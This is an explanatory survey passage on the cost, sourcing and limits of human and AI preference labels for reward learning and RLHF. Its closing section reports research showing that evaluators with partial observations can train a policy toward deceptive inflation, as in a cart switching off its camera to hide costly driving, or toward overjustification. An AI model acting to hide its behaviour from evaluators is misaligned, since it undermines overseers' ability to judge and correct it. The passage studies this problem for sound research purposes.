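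Recent work still relies heavily on simulated judges, although some of it checks the results with people. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced simulated labels with human ones on seven sets of recordings. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one walking dataset fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Four people without a background in robotics labeled the four robot-arm datasets. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) notes that current methods for learning from fixed recordings still need many labels.

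Label counts are also a poor measure of human effort, because some labels take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier studies that compared whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures feedback in minutes because it compares preferences with sparse labels, which are quicker to give. After 20 minutes of feedback, all the preference methods performed considerably better, but preferences alone had no obvious effect on the paper's safety measure, the agent's "grass rate". After 40 minutes, only one method stood out on that measure.

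### A bound on the number of comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general bound for linear rewards, r = w·φ, with d known features. They start with single choices, such as a response to a prompt, and then extend the result to whole trajectories. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy chosen by their method falls short of the best return by at most

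C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) × coverage

C is a constant. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and if there are already many features, doubling their number takes about twice as many. Unlike the bounds for learning from demonstrations, this bound does not grow with the number of states. Fitting a reward to the cart's three features takes no more comparisons in a large city than in a small one, as long as the coverage is equally good. However, the proof assumes that somebody has already supplied the right features.

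The factor γ accounts for comparisons with obvious answers. If M is the largest size the reward can have, γ is 1/(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)). Raising M from 2 to 6 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 1,800, because answers can become so predictable that they provide almost no information. The bound is for the worst case, and a learner that chooses its comparisons well may need far fewer.

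*Coverage* measures how well the compared pairs vary the features that matter for the best policy. In full, it is

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ\* − v)‖

Here φ\* is the best policy's average feature list and v is a reference list, such as the most common one in the data. Σ is a matrix that summarises how the features differ within the compared pairs. With a single feature, coverage is the distance between φ\* and v divided by the typical difference within a pair. Suppose the best policy crosses 40 metres less lawn than the reference trip. If the compared trips typically differ by 20 metres of lawn, coverage is 2. If they typically differ by 4 metres, coverage is 10, and the same guarantee needs 25 times as many comparisons. If no pair differs in close passes, the answers contain no information about b, however many there are.

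The bound applies to a method that Zhu and colleagues call pessimistic. The method scores each policy by the lowest return it would get under any coefficients reasonably consistent with the answers, then picks the policy with the highest score.

The usual method takes the best-fitting coefficients. Suppose the cart tries a new route once, the owner prefers it by mistake, and nobody compares it again. The best-fitting reward for that route is as high as the model allows, so the cart will take it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four options in which the usual method's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n > 1, while the cautious method's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on the cautious one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

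The pessimistic calculation may not be directly usable with a neural network. A common substitute is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the one that produced the original data, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to do this. The same mathematics gives a rule for active selection, which is to compare options that differ in ways the earlier pairs covered poorly. For example, after many questions about lawn, the cart's next questions should be about close passes.

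### The trips behind the labels

Label counts don't include the practice needed to produce trips to compare. In PEBBLE's walking and running tasks with 1,400 labels, a simulated judge answered 140 questions per session for two of the three bodies, with 20,000 steps of practice between sessions, so the ten sessions took about 200,000 steps. When a person taught Hejna and Sadigh's robot arm to close a door, they gave 10 labels per session, with 10,000 steps between sessions, or 1,000 steps of practice per label.

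In a simulator, this practice may cost about as much as the labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a policy on an Atari game took a day and cost about $25 in computing time. Five thousand labels took about five hours of human work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Free labels would have cut the total cost by only about 60 per cent.

On a street, the early trips may be dangerous and uninformative, since an untrained policy moves erratically and a person may have little reason to prefer one erratic clip to another. People also can't answer some questions until the policy has learned part of the task. Hejna and Sadigh explain that nobody can say where a robot should put a block until it has learned to pick one up. PEBBLE's initial practice helps with the first problem, but Hejna and Sadigh found that it brought little improvement on longer robot-arm tasks.

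Training on fixed recordings avoids new trips, but the recordings still have to include bad driving. A simulator can replace driving on real streets, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that building an accurate one often requires a lot of real data.

### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration can reduce the number of labels needed by letting the learner skip easy questions. If the owner drives route A once on Map 1, that is good evidence that A is better than B, so the learner can start with harder questions. DemPref, a method by Palan and colleagues, uses the demonstration to give each possible set of coefficients a starting probability, which is higher for coefficients that score the demonstrated trip well. It then updates these probabilities after each comparison.

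Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations where the true coefficients were hidden from it. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, it learned the coefficients as accurately as a method without demonstrations did with 30 comparisons on a driving task, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they concentrated the starting probabilities on the wrong coefficients.

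Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, using inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations or DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more of them thought DemPref produced the better robot and preferred to use it. The reward learned from demonstrations alone sometimes penalised going near an obstacle so heavily that the robot didn't try to reach its target. But people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. It reduces the number of answers but uses more computation to choose each question, and several people complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each one.

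Asking for a ranking can also yield more information per question. Ranking four trips gives six pairwise comparisons. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, ranking three trips was as useful as picking the best of five. Zhu and colleagues show that with enough data, fitting the ranking as a whole is more efficient than splitting it into pairs. But people can reliably rank only a few options at once, which limits this gain.

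All of these savings rely on something the learner has before it asks the first question. *UBP2* (2026) lists what earlier methods used, including reward models from similar tasks, recorded experience, demonstrations and a pretrained model of how the environment works. UBP2 starts with none of these. It learns a model of the environment as it explores, using uncertainty to guide it, so it still has to practise in the environment.

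Using few comparisons is easiest to justify when the reward has a simple form. To allow more complex rewards, Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2020 replacing the linear formula with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships and estimate the uncertainty at every point. For the cart, it could learn that the first metre of lawn matters more than the twentieth, and the uncertainty estimates could guide the choice of questions. The designer still has to choose the features, and the standard calculation slows down as data accumulates because its running time grows with the cube of the number of data points.

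### Other ways to use the same answers

The cross-entropy loss can give a mistaken answer a lot of influence. If the owner accidentally picks B over A when a is 0.5, the loss for that answer is about 6, and it keeps rising as the model becomes more confident that A is better. In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues propose another loss, *Soft-TAC*, based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

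loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(R₁ − R₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in return. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, no single answer's term in the average can exceed 2. Once the model predicts a much higher return for A than for B, the accidental answer has almost no effect on the fit, but the same is true of a correct answer that contradicts a prediction this strong.

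Muslimani and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, labelling mistakes don't change the best reward under Soft-TAC. They assume that each pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, and that the model can represent a reward that agrees with all the correct labels. The cross-entropy loss has no such guarantee. In their experiments, reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed those trained with cross-entropy on Lunar Lander and two simulated-robot tasks, and captured different driving styles more clearly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

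In that limit, Soft-TAC also discards useful information. Suppose the owner compares D and E 100 times and picks D 88 times. Cross-entropy uses that proportion to estimate that D is better by 2, which gives a = 0.5. Soft-TAC uses only the fact that D won more often, so it scores all values of a above 0.45 equally. The cross-entropy estimate is more precise, but it is correct only if the owner's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and real people's mistakes may not.

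*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the version of RLHF that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Turning this round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

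r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. This leaves a cross-entropy loss that contains only the policy, which training can minimise without a reinforcement learning loop. If the cart starts by taking D and E equally often and its owner prefers D 88 per cent of the time, the fitted policy takes D on 88 per cent of trips with β = 1 and on 98 per cent with β = 0.5.

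This saves computation but still needs the labels. If all the comparisons come from old trips, they may not cover what the new policy does, so a team may have to collect more. As with behavioural cloning, the cart also has no reward formula to reuse on a new map.

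## What preference data costs for language models

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed only a few seconds to choose between two clips of a simulated robot. Choosing between two answers from a language model takes longer, because someone has to read both answers and the conversation before them, and often has to check whether the answers are true. Teams usually pay several people to judge each pair.

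### From a prompt to a label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia turns chatbot requests, such as one to fix a Python script, into training data. The researchers took coding prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered, and removed tasks with unsafe content or personal information. For each remaining task, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer.

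Nvidia hired annotators through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Three to five annotators, all of whom must have worked in software engineering, judge this request independently. Each reads the conversation and both answers, and may search the web but may not use a language model. They rate each answer on five scales and justify each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. They then choose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or reject both answers, and explain the choice in 10 to 50 words.

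The average conversation in the dataset has 2,638 characters and the average answer has 1,695, so each annotator reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, before checking or writing anything.

Annotators also need training. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the course given to annotators of an earlier Nvidia dataset, which ended with a test on 35 sample responses. At least two people then reviewed each annotation, in addition to automated checks.

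Researchers discard many finished labels before training a reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) record each choice as a number from −3 to 3, keep the three numbers closest together, and discard the pair if those three span more than 2 points. If four people answer −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is discarded. This rule removed 10 per cent of the pairs. The researchers also dropped 22 per cent of the rest because the average rounded to zero, meaning no clear preference, which left 7,118 comparisons.

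About 70 of every 100 labelled pairs therefore remain. With three annotators per pair, each usable comparison takes more than four human judgements. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, had similar losses. Three doctoral students labelled every pair, and the team discarded 23 per cent of the items for invalid criteria and then 15 per cent for conflicting preferences. Such rules remove real differences of opinion as well as careless answers.

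### Who labelled the main datasets

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons of summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, and Touvron and colleagues (2023) used it on a much larger scale for Meta's Llama 2.

Most labels in the largest recent collections come from machines. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Over 99 per cent of the pairs include text written by language models, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built two datasets for *Human or Synthetic?* in which models wrote and labelled everything.

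| Released | Dataset | Source | Size | Who chose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Stiennon and colleagues | About 65,000 comparisons | People |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses each | People |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Touvron and colleagues | About 1.4 million comparisons | People |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 7,118 comparisons | People |
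| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Wang and colleagues | 40,476 comparisons | More than 6,400 people |
| 2025 | SynPref-40M | Liu and colleagues | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Mostly machines, with some human checks |
| 2026 | Synthetic helpfulness and summaries | Banerjee and colleagues | About 105,000 and 110,000 comparisons | One language model |

The dataset sizes are not all measured in the same units. An InstructGPT prompt with 4 ranked responses gives 6 pairs, and one with 9 gives 36. The count for HelpSteer3-Preference includes pairs with no overall preference, which Nvidia released but did not use for training.

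The table also leaves out most of what AI companies use. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the HelpSteer sets are the largest recent human preference datasets that developers have released for their models. He adds that the balance between human and machine labels used for the latest models is unknown.

### Prices and a worked budget

Few first-hand prices are public, and they cover different kinds of work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at labelling hate speech in TikTok comments, a quicker task than comparing two long answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning.

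| Source | Unit | Human price | Machine price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One annotated pair | $0.10 to $0.70 | Not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One preference pair | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | One hate-speech label | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | One comparison | $2 to $5 | About a tenth as much |

None of these is a reliable market price for a human comparison in 2025 or 2026. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their figure is only an estimate from their own project, where some co-authors labelled pairs without pay. Banerjee and colleagues derived $1.30 from what another team spent in 2022 on people who tried to provoke harmful answers from a model.

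A budget built from the separate parts shows why the prices vary so much:

cost = (usable comparisons ÷ share kept) × annotators per pair × hours per label × hourly rate

A team that wants 10,000 usable comparisons and keeps 70 per cent of its pairs, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, must label about 14,250 pairs. With three annotators per pair, it needs about 42,700 labels. The TikTok study paid £9 an hour through the recruitment platform Prolific, whose fee added a third, bringing the total to about $16 an hour. Liu and colleagues report that a label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The middle row of this table assumes 2 minutes per label.

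| Time per label | Hours of work | Total cost | Cost per usable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 119 | $1,900 | $0.19 |
| 2 minutes | 1,420 | $22,800 | $2.28 |
| 5 minutes | 3,560 | $57,000 | $5.70 |

A single two-minute label costs $0.53. Using three annotators raises this to $1.60, and the discards raise it to $2.28. Published prices may therefore differ partly because some are per label and others are per finished comparison.

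This budget covers only the annotators' time and the platform's fee. Somebody also has to write the instructions, train the annotators, review their work and prepare the software that will use the data. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. He expects teams to throw out more of the early batches because annotators and buyers are still working out what they want. He gives no price per comparison, but says that teams have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

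### Why labels age

Training can change a language model's answers in ways that the old comparisons don't cover. Suppose an early policy gives short answers that are often wrong, and annotators pick the correct answer in each pair. After training, the policy is nearly always correct but has started to repeat itself. Few of the old pairs contain a repetitive answer, so the reward model has little data for learning how much to penalise repetition.

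The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of answers from the current policy or a closely related model, which Lambert calls *on-policy* data. He says the need for it is not well documented, but cites research in which it worked better than public collections of other models' answers. Llama 2's developers collected their comparisons in 14 stages. A public dataset starts to age before its release. Nvidia released HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025, using answers from models chosen because they were popular in August 2024.

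Labels are therefore a recurring cost. The team can reuse its prompts, but it needs new answers and new judgements of them. Vendors also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team that realises its policy isn't ready may be unable to postpone the work and have to pay for comparisons of answers it no longer cares about.

### Why expert labels cost more

Expert annotators are harder to find, and their comparisons take longer. HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, work experience for coding tasks, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The average coding task contained about 7,500 characters of conversation and answers, while the average general task contained about 6,000. An annotator may also have to trace an error through the code, which takes longer than reading it.

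Wang and colleagues say that pay on the HelpSteer3-Preference project depended on skill and local living costs, but they don't publish the rates. Lambert reports that buyers must book mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. None of these sources gives a first-hand figure for how much more an expert comparison costs than an ordinary one.

It is less clear whether the extra expense is necessary. Wang and colleagues argue that specialist labels must be valuable because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists despite having the strongest language models. This is indirect evidence, since the companies may use specialists for work that the models can't yet do and leave routine comparisons to machines. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their own annotators on mathematics and code, but few of those annotators were experts in everything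 they had to judge. Liu's team considered models with search and other tools the only practical way to judge pairs that require expertise without paying for experts.

### Using a language model as the annotator

The main way to avoid these costs is *AI feedback*, in which a language model chooses the better answer. Banerjee and colleagues' procedure is typical:

1. A model with 8 billion parameters writes a user's request, based on a short description of an imaginary person, and then writes two answers to it.
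2. A larger model, the *judge*, reads the request and both answers and picks one.
3. The judge repeats this 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decides the label.

The random order matters because language models can favour an answer because of its position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people chose the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier research that found position biases of 25 to 75 per cent when GPT-4 and Claude were used as judges.

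Writing the requests and answers for the helpfulness dataset cost about $16. The 32 rounds of judging cost $1,053, more than 98 per cent of the total, even though each judgement cost only about 0.03 cents.

Estimates of how much AI labels save have varied. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Harrison Lee and colleagues (2023) estimated that human labels cost more than ten times as much as AI labels, and Dubois and colleagues (2023) put the ratio at about 50 in *AlpacaFarm*. Banerjee and colleagues' prices give ratios of about 130 for helpfulness and 67 for summaries. The ratio depends on how many times the AI model labels each comparison, how long the texts are, and how much human annotators would have been paid.

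Cheaper labels are useful only if they train a good policy. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of data at the same budget. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with direct preference optimisation. They used another language model to estimate how often each trained model's answers were better than reference answers.

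For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on that task. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, and one model's win rate then fell from 88 to 79 per cent as the budget rose to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data from HelpSteer3-Preference, two of the three models beat their best results with synthetic data, but on summaries human data never matched synthetic data.

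Training on small amounts of human data could make a model worse. The Qwen model won 41 per cent of summary comparisons before training, but only 20 per cent after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000 human comparisons, at an estimated cost of $7,800, to return to 41 per cent.

The human price of $1.30 probably understates the advantage of synthetic data, since at least three annotators labelled each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. But the win rates may overstate it. On 50 comparisons per task, the judge that scored the final policies agreed with two of the researchers, acting as annotators, about as often as the two agreed with each other. The researchers did not report a similar check for the different judge that labelled the training data. If both judges score answers higher for the same irrelevant features, synthetic data will do well in this test without making the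 answers more useful to people.

### Inherited bias and shared errors

The HelpSteer3-Preference paper notes that data labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's own judgement, which reached 86 per cent accuracy on one common benchmark. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Users pay for these labels by the token, and OpenAI's terms can still restrict commercial use of them.

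Repeated votes help only with random mistakes. If a judge has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong answer each time, a majority of 32 independent votes will almost never be wrong. If a misconception raises that chance to 60 per cent, the majority will be wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, though the votes would look consistent. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, the average vote matched the majority about 90 per cent of the time, but that agreement doesn't show how often the majority was right.

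A second model may not fix this if both models learned the same misconception from similar training text. The policy is a particular concern because it may come from the same model family as the judge. Suppose both have learned to treat an outdated programming function as safe. The policy will recommend it, the judge will approve, and the reward model will learn to favour the mistake. A human annotator who knows the function's history could catch it, but hiring one brings back the cost of expertise.

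### Sending only some items to people

A team can give human annotators the items where they are likely to help most and leave the rest to a model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes such a system from the Allen Institute for AI. The system sorts items by features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers, then considers many ways to divide them between people and GPT-4. It uses a quadratic formula to predict how well the reward model resulting from each division will score on a benchmark, and selects the division with the highest predicted score.

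On the institute's own dataset, MultiPref, a mix with about 37 per cent human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human label, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

The 37 per cent figure leaves out the cost of learning how to divide the items. To fit the formula, the researchers needed both human and GPT-4 labels for the same items, and they trained reward models on many mixtures of the two. MultiPref has 10,461 items, each with four human labels, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). The method saves money only if the formula also works on later datasets. Miranda reports similar patterns on several other datasets, again as measured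 by the benchmark.

Simply combining human and synthetic data does not bring the same benefit. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95 to 99 per cent on human data. On summaries, their Llama model won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons with these mixtures, against 59 per cent with human data alone and 72 per cent with the best synthetic set. They divided the money without considering which items needed human annotation, whereas Miranda's system selects those items.

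### People and models checking each other

Liu and colleagues use human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. People first verify a small set of pairs. A reward model trained on machine labels then predicts the human choices, and its mistakes show where more data would help. For each mistake, the system retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. Several language models are given similar examples that people have judged, and they label the new pairs. The cycle ran eight times and produced about a million pairs.

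The second stage needs no further human work. It checks tens of millions of public pairs against the latest reward model and another trained only on human-verified labels, and uses language models to review some of the doubtful cases. About 26 million pairs passed.

Liu and colleagues tested the contribution of each part during the first cycle. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human checking brought the largest improvement, 2.3 points above the starting model. The quality of the checking also mattered in a separate test, where the same annotators labelled three different subsets of the data. Their labels improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each item, search engines and language models. The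 0.4-point gain may only reflect which subset they labelled, since reward models trained on the three subsets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points.

Most of the human contribution to Skywork's data therefore came from people working with machines. Nvidia banned language models from its annotation work, so the two companies mean different things by a human label. Skywork's approach may also let a model's errors back into the data, because an annotator who asks the model to check a fact may accept a wrong answer.

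The work took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Liu and colleagues offer a sample $50,000 budget for a team doing similar work, with $25,000 for 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and $25,000 for 500,000 machine labels at $0.05 each. They also include several million automatically checked pairs at $0.01 each, which would put the total tens of thousands of dollars over budget. They assume one human label per pair. If three annotators labeled each pair and the same share were discarded as in HelpSteer2-Preference, the 50,000 human labels would yield about 11,700 usable comparisons.

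## What comparisons fail to reveal about what people want

More labels reduce random error in a reward model. But even unlimited labels wouldn't correct the error that arises when people's answers depend on something other than what they want, such as what they noticed or how much of the behaviour they could see.

### Differences that annotators overlook

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a single-author preprint, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

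log-odds of choosing the first option = default + attention × true difference

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing the first option and the chance of choosing the second, so 0 means an even split. The true difference is the one a person would find between the options after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that sets how strongly this difference affects the choice. The default is a tendency unrelated to merit, such as favouring a familiar format. With a default of 0 and an attention of 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

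Suppose one medical answer from a language model is better than another by 2 units of reward, because the other gives a wrong dose. If annotators pay full attention, 88 per cent of them choose the better answer. If they pay one-tenth as much attention, 55 per cent do, and a Bradley–Terry fit estimates the difference as 0.2. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't move it closer to 2. A nearly even split can mean that the two answers are equally good or that most people missed the mistake, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

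Even finding out which answer is better takes many more labels when attention is low. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of labels. For small differences between answers, the bound grows with 1/attention², so cutting attention to one-tenth raises it about a hundredfold. For a difference of 2, it rises about 76-fold, and keeping the chance of error to 5 per cent takes at least 2 labels with full attention and at least 82 with one-tenth.

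A default preference, such as one for better formatting, can lead most annotators to choose the wrong answer. Suppose the answer with the wrong dose is better formatted. If formatting lowers the log-odds of choosing the correct answer by 0.5 and correctness raises them by 0.2, the log-odds are −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. Only 43 per cent of annotators then choose the correct answer, and collecting more labels strengthens the evidence for the wrong one.

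The fitted ranking can also be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three options, here called X, Y and Z, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Attention differs between pairs, as it might if Y and Z were easier to compare because they shared a layout.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
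| X and Z | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

No set of scores can reproduce all three log-odds. If X is 0.1 above Y and Y is 0.5 above Z, then X should be 0.6 above Z, but the answers put it only 0.1 above. With Z at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives compromise scores of about 0.27 for X and 0.33 for Y, so Y ranks first because its win over Z was easy to see.

Xing tested for this inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each option explains people's choices, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models in the largest connected group. Loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in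 simulated votes that followed a single score (p = 0.008).

The misfit is small, and counting ties as half a win for each model weakens the result to p = 0.06 or higher. Xing also acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern even if every voter paid attention. Passing the test would not have shown that the scores were right either, because a consistent preference for a certain format creates no loops.

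Recording how long people take to choose could help show how large a difference they see between two options. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a single choice revealed a little about the size of the difference, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing. But these people were looking for a visible difference, and an annotator who doesn't notice a wrong dose in an answer might also choose quickly.

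### Annotators who want different things

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. This figure could have more than one explanation. Annotators might all want the same thing but each choose the better answer only 84 per cent of the time, which would produce an agreement rate of about 73 per cent (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Or 84 per cent of annotators might always prefer one kind of answer and 16 per cent the other, which would produce the same rate without the minority making any mistakes.

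In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited answers about randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

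Suppose 60 per cent of the people who compare the cart's routes on Map 1 care only about speed. The other 40 per cent are parents, who mind close passes but don't mind routes that cross lawn. Suppose also that nobody makes a mistake when comparing routes.

| Question | People in a hurry | Parents | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | C | B | 60% choose C |
| A or C? | C | A | 60% choose C |
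| A or B? | B | B | 100% choose B |

Route B wins an average of 70 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 60 per cent and A wins 20 per cent, so the fitted reward ranks them B, C, A. People in a hurry would rank them C, B, A, and parents would rank them B, A, C, so the pooled ranking matches neither group's. Route B may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose it as one. If the team had left A out of the comparisons, C would have come first.

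The rule also gives annotators who understand it an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If people in a hurry falsely claim to prefer A to B, the share for B falls to 40 per cent and C wins with 60.

Pooling can do more harm when a minority cares much more than the majority. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, who need the information badly. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it and 20 per cent gain 20 units, the average user gains 3.2 units, but four out of five comparisons go against including the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by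 average value from such comparisons alone, because each one shows which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

As a remedy, they propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They also gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

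| Training labels | Score used | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores reduced the problem only when the researchers used the low end of the range, which penalises answers that the two groups of annotators would score very differently. Using the low end cut the rate by almost half and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. It suits cases where one group is guarding against harm. In the admissions example, it could make things worse, because people also disagree about answers that give information about the grant.

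Another remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each group. The table shows that this preserves each standard, since the model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely preferred a harmful response. But the team has to record which group gave each label and still needs a rule for combining the models. Each model also gets less data. With ten equal groups, each gets a tenth of the labels, which makes its possible shortfall about three times as large under the bound by Zhu and colleagues.

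### Judges who see only part of what happened

People often judge behaviour from incomplete evidence. Someone using a chatbot that searches the web may see the answer but not the pages it came from. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when evaluators guess at what they cannot see, then choose the option they expect to have the higher return.

Suppose the cart's owner judges trips from the cart's recordings, and the cart can switch its camera off. If it takes route B with the camera off, the true cost is 16, but the owner sees only a six-minute trip with some missing footage. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the cart drove over 20 metres of lawn during the gap, they expect a cost of 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. This is lower than the cost of 10 for a fully recorded trip on route A, so the owner's answers train the cart to switch off its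 camera. The owner would prefer A only if they thought the chance was above 40 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy causes people to overestimate its return by more than they would for the truly best policy, so it looks better. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

An owner who is too suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose the camera normally doesn't show the ground, and the owner thinks any unfilmed trip had an even chance of crossing 20 metres of lawn. An ordinary trip on route A then seems to cost 15. If the cart spends two extra minutes filming the untouched lawn, the trip costs 12 and the owner prefers it, even though the filming wastes time. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some true return to avoid being underestimated.

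Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators' observations depend in a fixed way on what happened. They prove that if standard RLHF with unlimited answers favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of these two problems. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent the problems.

Reward learning can work better when the method accounts for what evaluators believe when they see each recording. In four simulated settings, where an agent installed software and people saw only a log, the standard method never learned the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs learned it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. But this version can't always work. If the owner thinks missing footage is equally likely to hide a trip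 with a penalty of 6 and one with a penalty of 16, their answers depend only on the average, 11. A reward function that swaps the two penalties fits those answers just as well, but it makes driving on the lawn the better choice whenever the camera is off.

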